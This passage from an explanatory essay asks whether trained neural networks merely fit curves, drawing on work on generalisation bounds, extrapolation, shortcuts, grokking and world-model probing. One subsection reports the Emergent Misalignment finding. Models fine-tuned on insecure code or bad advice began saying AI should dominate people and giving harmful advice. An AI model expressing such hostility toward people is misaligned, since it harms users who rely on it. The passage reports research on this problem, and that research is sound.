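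where n is the number of examples and C is the number of bits in a compressed description of the model, using a code chosen before seeing the data. Test error here means the expected error on new examples from the same source.

For 50,000 pictures, storing each of Inception's 1.65 million parameters in 16 bits makes the square root about 13.5, so the guarantee is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the trained model could be compressed to 8,000 bits, the square root would be about 0.24 at 95 per cent confidence, and the guarantee would be useful. Wilson cites a similar guarantee that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Unlike capacity, the guarantee also distinguishes a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so a network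 that has memorised them cannot be compressed very far.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this leaves an explanatory gap. The guarantee is useful only if the models that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, and that is an assumption about the problem. They know of no theorem that links generalisation to the simplicity of an individual model in the way that the classical theorem links it to the capacity of a family. Simplicity also depends on how the data are described. In the two-weight example, suppose the second input is a length recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. The training input becomes (1,20), the smallest-norm fit becomes roughly (0.012,0.249), and the answer for the new input (1,0) drops from 1 to 0.012. Program length similarly depends on the programming language, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) names this dependence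 as the main limitation of the theory of induction built on program length.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Nobody disputes the formula, and it can certify a particular model after training, but it doesn't explain why training so often produces a compressible model that fits real data. Wilson attributes this to a tendency towards short descriptions in both large networks and naturally occurring data, but he calls it an open question why the tendency seems stronger in larger networks.

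There is direct evidence of a bias towards simplicity, at least in some settings. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol or on the last three. The second kind of rule includes the first as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. When the simpler rule was enough, the transformers used it. An older type of network, the LSTM, needed much more capacity to do the same. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) lists several studies that found a bias towards simplicity in neural networks, but also one that found it lacking.

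The optimiser may contribute less to this lean than the two-weight example suggests. Wilson points to experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until the loss was low, and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks. If a small network can explain the data, then a large network picked at random from all the parameter settings that fit the data will probably generalise. This is because vastly more settings of the large network reproduce the small network's function than fit the data but fail on new examples. One reason there are so many is that if a unit never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the output.

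The bound on the share of wrong predictions is roughly w × d × W × D / n, leaving out constants and logarithms, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. If the large network is 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, and the small one is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, the bound is useful only with well over 300,000 examples. That is still far fewer than the large network's roughly nine million parameters. The result also holds when some labels are wrong. But it assumes that a small network can explain the data, and nobody has shown how small such a network could be for photographs or ordinary text.

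Other researchers are working on theories of the training process. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) divide the possible changes in a network's outputs on the training examples into those that training makes and those that it does not. They prove that label errors confined to the second group do not affect any test prediction, which would explain benign overfitting. In one of their experiments, changes in the outputs on the training examples predicted changes on the test examples with a correlation of 0.99. However, the calculation follows the path that training took, so it is more useful for explaining a run than for forecasting one.

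Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the field but call current understanding "primitive". They point to simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and to simple laws that describe how test performance changes with scale. They expect a theory that mostly predicts averages, such as overall test error, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Two networks with the same average error can still give different outputs for particular inputs, so finding out what a given model does with new cases requires testing that model.

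## Testing a fitted model on new cases

People who call a model curve fitting often expect it to be reliable between its training examples and unreliable beyond them. This holds for the five points used so far. At x = 2.5, the best line, the four-unit network and the degree-4 polynomial predict 3.3, 3.0 and 2.8. At x = 5, beyond the last point, their predictions differed by as much as 10. The claim about limits extends this pattern to models with thousands or millions of input variables, where it is much harder to say which new cases lie between the examples.

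### Interpolation in many dimensions

A generous definition counts a new input as between the examples if each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate in the training data. The input is then inside the data's *bounding box*. Suppose there are n training points with d coordinates each, all independent and uniformly distributed. In any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking from lowest to highest, so it avoids both ends with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). The probability that it does so in every coordinate is

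((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. With 1,000 training points, the formula gives a new point about a 0.2 per cent chance of falling inside the box around the training points. With 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the chance is 88 per cent, but the box is then a poor guide because most of it is empty.

The usual definition therefore uses the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For the points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), the hull is a triangle that fills half of the bounding box, and the point (0.8,0.8) is in the box but outside the hull. In ten dimensions, with the origin and one point at distance 1 along each axis, the hull fills only one part in 3,628,800 of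 the box.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That threshold is roughly 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and a 459-digit number for 3,072 dimensions.

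The team also tested three collections of real pictures, which are not spread evenly because neighbouring pixels tend to match. They cut a small patch from the centre of each picture and counted how many test patches fell inside the hull of the training patches. The share fell roughly exponentially as the patches grew, and was negligible well before they reached the size of a whole picture. The team then repeated the test with random selections from the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each picture. On CIFAR, 92 per cent of the test pictures fell inside the hull with 10 of these numbers, 21 per cent with 20, and none with 30.

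The team concluded that working models almost always extrapolate and still perform well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the new cases come from the same source as the training examples. On the hull definition, the claim about limits is false, because working image classifiers routinely go beyond their examples. However, this definition puts an ordinary test photograph in the same category as a screen of random static, so users cannot rely on it to identify which inputs to worry about. Balestriero and his colleagues also used their results to question the definition as a guide to performance.

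### Low-dimensional surfaces

Whether a point is between two others also depends on how the points are described. The training points (1,0) and (0,1) lie on the unit circle, and a new point halfway along the arc between them is at about (0.71,0.71). In these coordinates, the new point is outside the hull, the straight segment joining the training points. If each point is described by its angle instead, the training points are at 0 and 90 degrees and the new point is at 45, halfway between them.

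Many researchers think that natural data lie near curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them, an idea known as the *manifold hypothesis*. For example, photographs of one face under different lighting contain thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways. Building on this idea, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that networks interpolate along such surfaces.

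He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 pictures, then studied the 128 numbers each network computed just before its final decision. A second network compressed those 128 numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and reconstructed them. He fed the reconstructions back into the original network, whose parameters he left unchanged, and measured its accuracy. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the accuracy, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. In these compressed descriptions, the great majority of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

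With 16 numbers, only about half of the test pictures were inside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example. Distance better predicted whether the network would classify a picture correctly. The network usually classified a picture just outside the hull correctly if it was close to an example, but was at risk of misclassifying pictures inside the hull that were far from every example.

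This is good evidence that distance matters, at least for small image classifiers tested on data from the same source. But the distances are between descriptions of the images that the network learned in training, and two photographs can have similar descriptions while differing in almost every pixel. To predict where such a network will fail, we need to know which features make the descriptions similar, and we can't learn that just from calling the process "interpolation".

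An older example by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shows what happens when the description is wrong. He trained a small network to copy its input, using only even numbers. It copied other even numbers correctly but gave wrong answers for odd ones. On the number line, 7 is between 6 and 8, but if the numbers are in binary, every even number ends in 0. The last digit is then constant in the training data, so 7 is outside the hull and the data contain no evidence about what to do when that digit is 1.

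Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, retells this example and concludes that both sides of the dispute are probably right, because most predictions extrapolate from the hull but come close to interpolating on the low-dimensional surface. He accepts that neural networks are literally "sophisticated curve fitters", but denies that this rules out understanding. On his definition, a system understands some property of its subject if it contains a model that tracks real regularities and can use that model to derive predictions it hasn't memorised. He thinks networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured, with many locally reliable pieces and few general principles. His example of more unified understanding is Kepler's ellipse, from which all of a planet's positions follow.

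If fitting and interpolation rule out real intelligence, they may rule out much of human intelligence too. The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020) that brains also work by fitting very many parameters to very many examples. On their account, evolution and experience sample the world so densely that the brain can do tasks such as recognising faces by local interpolation, without needing to extract simple rules. The argument is strongest for quick, automatic abilities like perception. It explains less about how people came up with the law of gravitation, and the three neuroscientists treat deliberate reasoning as built on top of direct fit.

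### Chollet's tests of novelty

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, uses the term *local generalisation* for performance that is good near the training examples and declines with distance from them. He has called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Chollet also designed the ARC tests, whose puzzles are meant to be new to anyone who attempts them. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. It puts an AI system into a small game without stating the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people need on their first attempt.

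At first the results supported him. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 as 0.51 per cent in March and 7.78 per cent in July. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in the results released in December, but only with a special test setup.

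Chollet's current position allows for this progress. In the summary of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder reports that he credits the advances since 2024 to *test-time adaptation*, in which a system changes its approach while working on a new problem. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, in Fast Company Middle East, still described him as arguing that current models are limited in novel situations.

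The successful systems adapt, but they need not change the fitted function to do so. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tries a short series of actions, then records the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out in files it can consult later. Nobody trained its parameters on the test games. Zeng and colleagues built a system that writes each game's mechanism as a computer program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. It scored about 99 per cent on the public games, again with unchanged parameters. A fixed function can evidently help discover an unfamiliar rule when it runs many times and can act on its earlier outputs. Chollet's description may still fit what such a function does in a single pass.

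### Shortcuts

Most models are tested on held-out data from the same source as the training examples, which is an easier test than ARC. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out examples right, and nobody used those examples to choose the model, its true accuracy on data from that source is probably between 88 and 92 per cent. This range does not apply to data from other sources, and the test does not show what the model relied on to get its answers.

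Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many examples of the resulting problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A *shortcut* is a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails under other conditions. In their simplest demonstration, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. The team then moved the shapes to other corners and found that the network was classifying them by position.

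An earlier experiment by Geirhos and others measured how much networks trained on ImageNet relied on texture as a shortcut. The team made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it about 22 per cent of the time. When the team trained the same type of network on pictures with scrambled textures, the figure rose to 81 per cent. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the data rather than the network's design. Scale also seems to help. In 2023, Google researchers reported 87 per cent for ViT-22B, an image network with 22 billion parameters.

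Shortcuts can matter in medicine. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. The team scored each network by the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on both systems scored 0.93 on held-out X-rays from them, but only 0.82 at a third hospital. Ranking the held-out X-rays by hospital system alone would have scored 0.86. Networks could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, so they had the information needed for this shortcut.

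In each of these cases, the shortcut was a real pattern in the training data. These cases therefore support the claim about what is learned no better than the networks that learned the intended rule did, since "elephant skin means elephant" is a rule too. Freeborn points out that a shortcut can compress the training data just as a better rule would. This also limits the compression-based guarantees from the last section, which apply only to new examples from the same source. The practical remedy is to test the model on cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, which requires someone to suspect the shortcut first.

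### Equal scores and different behaviour

Held-out data can also fail to distinguish between models that behave differently elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this *underspecification* in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters, β for how fast infected people infect others and γ for how fast they recover. At the start, cases grow at the rate β − γ. The pairs β = 0.5, γ = 0.25 and β = 0.35, γ = 0.1 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, so early case counts fit them equally well. The share of the population infected at the peak, however, depends on the ratio R = β/γ:

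peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

This gives 15 per cent for the first pair and 36 per cent for the second. More early data of the same kind would barely help to choose between the pairs, because the early counts carry almost no information about the ratio.

The team then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on held-out pictures, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The team found similar variation in medical models and language models. The usual test had not revealed these differences, which appeared under distribution shift, when the new cases differed systematically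 from the training data.

The gaps can be even larger in language tasks. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. (*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Although all the copies had learned from the same examples, some relied heavily on shared words and others much less.

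Despite these findings, held-out scores are generally useful for choosing between models. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many image models and found that those with better held-out accuracy usually also did better on shifted data, often in a nearly straight-line relationship. They also found exceptions, and someone who plans to use one particular model still needs to test that copy under the conditions it will face.

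### Narrow training with broad effects

New data can change a model's behaviour far from those data, although the picture of a fitted surface suggests that the change will be mainly local. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the security holes. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. In about 20 per cent of its answers, it said that AI should dominate people, gave harmful advice or showed similar hostility. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. On a wider set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

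Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the examples showed an assistant harming an unsuspecting user.

A test on held-out coding requests would have missed all this, because those requests come from the same source as the fine-tuning examples. It would have shown that the model had learned to write insecure code, as it was trained to do.

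Later work found the effect with other data and in much smaller models. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The same researchers later trained a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, but to do so they had to add a penalty for changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, training moved towards the broadly misaligned version, which reached a lower loss for a given size of change in the parameters. This is an example of inductive bias, like the smallest-norm solutions in the last section, but here the bias favoured an unwanted function.

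The change is fairly easy to reverse in at least some models. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore one of theirs. But someone has to notice the problem first, and here the symptoms appeared on subjects far removed from the data that caused them. The experiments are also evidence against the simplest form of the claim about what a model learns. If a model had only stored an answer for each region of its inputs, training it on code should not have changed what it said about the future of humanity. It must connect the two through something more general, and finding out what that is would require looking inside the network.

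### New results in physics and mathematics

In emergent misalignment, a model generalizes beyond its training examples in an unwelcome way. To test whether models can also generalize usefully on hard problems, researchers need questions whose answers were not available during training.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems from specialists, with unpublished answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A leading expert in the right subfield could solve most of them in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 at an average cost of about $2.30. No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists then found that the mistakes were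 in their own solutions.

Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems. The researchers infer that the best models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, because many of the problems depend on formulas that nobody had supplied. But memory alone could not produce the new answers. One problem required adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took a physicist who had worked on the original paper about a day. Two weaker systems, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. They fell back on the nearest known example, as the claim about limits would predict, while Astra adapted the calculation.

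The problems are still close to published work. Many contributors changed the parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers, and the researchers describe the collection as "turn-the-crank" research that uses known techniques. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the problems may have leaked. Each system attempted the full set only once in each setting. The results show that the best systems can reliably go from a known calculation to a similar new one, but provide less evidence about how far from known work these systems can go.

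A result in computer science from the same month goes further. A *3-SAT* problem is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for its n variables satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. Known methods reduced the exponent to a fraction of n, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that no method could make that fraction arbitrarily small. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a computer-checked proof. A model at OpenAI found a similar result independently.

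The running time is 2 to the power of a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

If we use base-2 logarithms and leave out the constant, this exponent is 0.75n when n is 2^64 and about 0.31n when n is 2^1024. The fraction shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

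The refutation also overturned less than it first seemed to. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them survive with slightly smaller exponents under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The algorithm's practical value matters little for judging the claim about limits, though. The model could not have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had found it, and much of the field had assumed the opposite for a quarter of a century.

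A defender of the claim about limits can reply that the model combined known techniques, and so interpolated between existing proofs. That may well be true, and it may also be true of most human proofs. But if refuting a well-known hypothesis counts as staying within the examples, then staying within the examples is not much of a limit. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to name in advance some problems that fitted models will not solve.

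Another reply is that a chat model's answer differs from a search 14 million tokens long. This is a fair point about the fitted function itself, which only assigns probabilities to the next token. During the search, the system runs that function repeatedly, adding each output to the next input. Repeating a simple step can produce a long calculation, so the function's limits in one step do not carry over to the whole process. Developers have usually trained such models by reward as well as on existing text.

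The results are evidence against the broad claim that a fitted model cannot produce correct answers beyond its examples, but narrower concerns remain. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists also have to choose worthwhile questions and turn them into calculations, and in their experience current systems are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to a better one when a problem proves too hard. Physics and mathematics also offer unusually clear ways to check an answer. A doctor using a model on patients from a new hospital may have no such check, so the evidence about shortcuts and underspecification applies fully there.

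Correct answers, even to entirely new problems, cannot establish which rule a model used to produce them. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, and the strongest scored above 95 per cent. But when the researchers read the models' written reasoning, they found correct answers that the reasoning did not support.

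## Finding out what rule a trained model uses

On a 12-hour clock there are 144 sums like "9 o'clock plus 5 hours". One program could store all 144 answers in a table. Another could combine rough rules, such as "an odd hour plus an odd number of hours gives an even hour", until only one answer remains. A third could add the two numbers and subtract 12 whenever the total exceeds 12. All three give the same output for every input, so we can't tell them apart by testing their outputs. But the claim about what is learned is true of the table and false of the program that adds.

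In larger tasks, a model that does well on held-out examples can't be using a plain table, because a table has no entry for an input that never occurred in training. It may still be using rough rules that happen to work on the held-out examples too. Freeborn compares two versions of a device that turns a date into the position of Mars in the sky. One follows smooth paths drawn through the recorded longitudes and latitudes, without representing any orbits. The other calculates where Earth and Mars are on their orbits and converts the direction from Earth to Mars into a longitude and latitude.

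Good performance can also come from an unexpected part of a system. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole hinged to a cart, and predict internally how the machine will respond. Some systems earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one system trained on images that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its internal predictions alone, performance dropped sharply on two of the three machines. The removed parts had been making up for a poor model of the physics.

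### Probing, intervening and retraining

A network's *activations* are the numbers its units output while it processes an input. To *probe* a network, researchers freeze its parameters, run it on many inputs and record the activations at one layer. They then train a small second model, the probe, to predict a quantity, such as the distance between a planet and its star, from those activations, and test it on new inputs. Most researchers use a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, because a more flexible probe might compute the quantity on its own.

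A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, which is the score achievable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score achievable from the whole input. The scores are values of R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. In one experiment with a small transformer, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, as if the network had lost track of the quantity. But the ceiling had fallen too, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the available range that the probe recovered was

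- before the change: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78
- after the change: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82

The new data contained less information about the quantity. Garg also rechecked four influential probing studies of language models and found that some of their claims hold, but that the input text alone largely explains others.

A score well above the floor shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers *intervene* by changing some activations while the network is running, leaving everything else alone, and watching the output. The crudest intervention, *ablation*, replaces a unit's output with zero or with its average. A more precise one changes the activations so that the probe reads a different value. If a network computes gravitational force from distance, doubling the distance encoded in its activations should cut the force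 it predicts to a quarter.

Researchers can also retrain the network on a few examples of a new task and study how it generalizes from them to other inputs. A network with a general rule for how planets move should need few examples to learn about forces. Retraining tests what the network can reuse, but it also changes the parameters, so it may damage the rule researchers are trying to find.

Some studies combine several of these tests. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study that used four criteria to determine what a network computes, two based on correlations and two on interventions of different strength. The study concluded that a transformer trained on oscillating systems had learned to use the matrix exponential, a standard formula for calculating such a system's future state.

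### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete accounts of a learned rule comes from a very small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. They used about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon matched all the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After thousands more passes over the same training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose quite quickly to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

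The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and it obtains those of the sum from two school formulas:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

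For 270 and 150 degrees, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1, while 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock score 0.87.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, and the network widens the gap by using several circles at once. Suppose that on a second circle each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30. The right answer scores 1 there too, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer 2 and every other answer at most 1. The trained network relied mainly on five such circles.

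Nanda's team tested this account. The parameters that represent the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, one for each circle. Most units in the middle of the network closely followed the products of sines and cosines that the formulas require. The network could no longer add when the team removed the five frequencies from its outputs, but it did slightly better than the unaltered network when they removed everything else instead.

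They also applied these measurements to earlier stages of training. The circular method had developed gradually while the test score was still poor, so for a while the network contained a general rule that its test results did not reveal. The score jumped only later, as a penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers.

The claim about what is learned is false of this network, but another network trained on the same sums may work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that average the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210 degrees, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and that line corresponds to the answer 2. The method fails for opposite hours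 such as 10 and 4, whose midpoint is the centre, so these networks also need several circles.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

The Ceres example raised the question of whether a fit has found a real orbit, and the same question applies to neural networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in a sequence, using 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. The team wanted to know whether the model had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ separated by a distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

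Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, is a form of retraining. It is easiest to follow in one of their simpler examples, a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right, right" ends at position 4. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, retrained the model on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They did this with 100 different labelled sets and calculated two measures:

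- *Respecting state* is high if sequences that end in the same position get the same prediction.
- *Distinguishing state* is high if sequences that end in different positions often get different predictions.

Both measures are needed, because a model that always predicts 0 scores perfectly on one and fails completely on the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on the walker's moves scored 0.48 and 0.68, although it always predicted legal next moves. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

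The state of an orbit is a list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team compared the transformer with a simple model that was given the true list. The retrained transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. After retraining on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it also predicted the remaining forces badly.

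The team then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include the distance. A simple method that had the true states led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were good enough to find it.

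This is strong evidence that the retrained network did not apply one law of gravitation. The original network may still have learned more than a surface, because Kepler predicted orbits accurately without any law of force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated that possibility in *From Kepler to Newton* by changing three features of the experiment.

Liu's team first replaced the coordinate tokens with ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token's parameters with an R² of only 0.86, which Liu's team considered too rough for calculating distances.

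That caused a new problem. When the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors built up until the planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and the network then predicted orbits better than the versions with bins did.

The last change was to the number of past positions the network could use. In Newton's mechanics, the next position is approximately

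2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so two positions are enough for a network that can supply the acceleration. Linear probes gave these results:

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The team called the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network was better at predicting many steps ahead, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares this network to a person who can tell where a ball will land without solving equations. He concludes that different models of the world can work equally well for a single task.

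Liu and colleagues call the Keplerian network a "curve-fitter", but it fits an ellipse whose parameters describe the real orbit, which is already more than the claim about what is learned allows. Their evidence for the Newtonian network is weaker than the R² of 0.999 makes it seem. They only used probes, so they did not test whether changing the encoded force would change the predicted orbit. Every simulated star also pulled equally hard at a given distance, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa's data the stars had different masses, so two positions would give a planet's location and velocity but not the strength of the pull. Liu and colleagues have therefore not shown that the short-context network can handle the harder problem Vafa's team set.

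Another reply is that retraining removed the evidence. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the frozen transformer. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the forces predicted by the probe had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After they retrained the whole network as Vafa's team had done, the correlation fell to 0.05. The retraining data came from our solar system, where every planet orbits the same star, and the researchers argue that this allowed training to discard information about speed and distance.

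Retraining can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a simulation of exploding stars, which no network predicted well, the correlation was at most about 0.2 with a frozen network but 0.71 after retraining, because the retraining taught the network the quantity that the test was supposed to measure.

These results justify caution about retraining, but they do not refute Vafa's. The objection about a single star applies to the solar-system test but not to the larger one, where the stars' masses varied. Being able to read the force with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Anyone who plans to adapt a network to new tasks will also have to retrain it, so how it behaves afterwards matters.

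The latest follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), repeated the force test with 25 known forces per orbit. It scored how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. An ordinary next-token transformer averaged 0.34. A version that used positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its own activations for each planet would change, averaged 0.54. Even the higher score is still far from Newton's law, and each figure comes from a single pretraining run. Adding bodies with no influence on a planet also disrupted the forecast of its orbit. The networks had seen only one planet at a time in training, but a network that applied Newton's law would not have changed its forecast.

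### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves in random legal games. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, yet more than 99 per cent of its predicted moves were legal.

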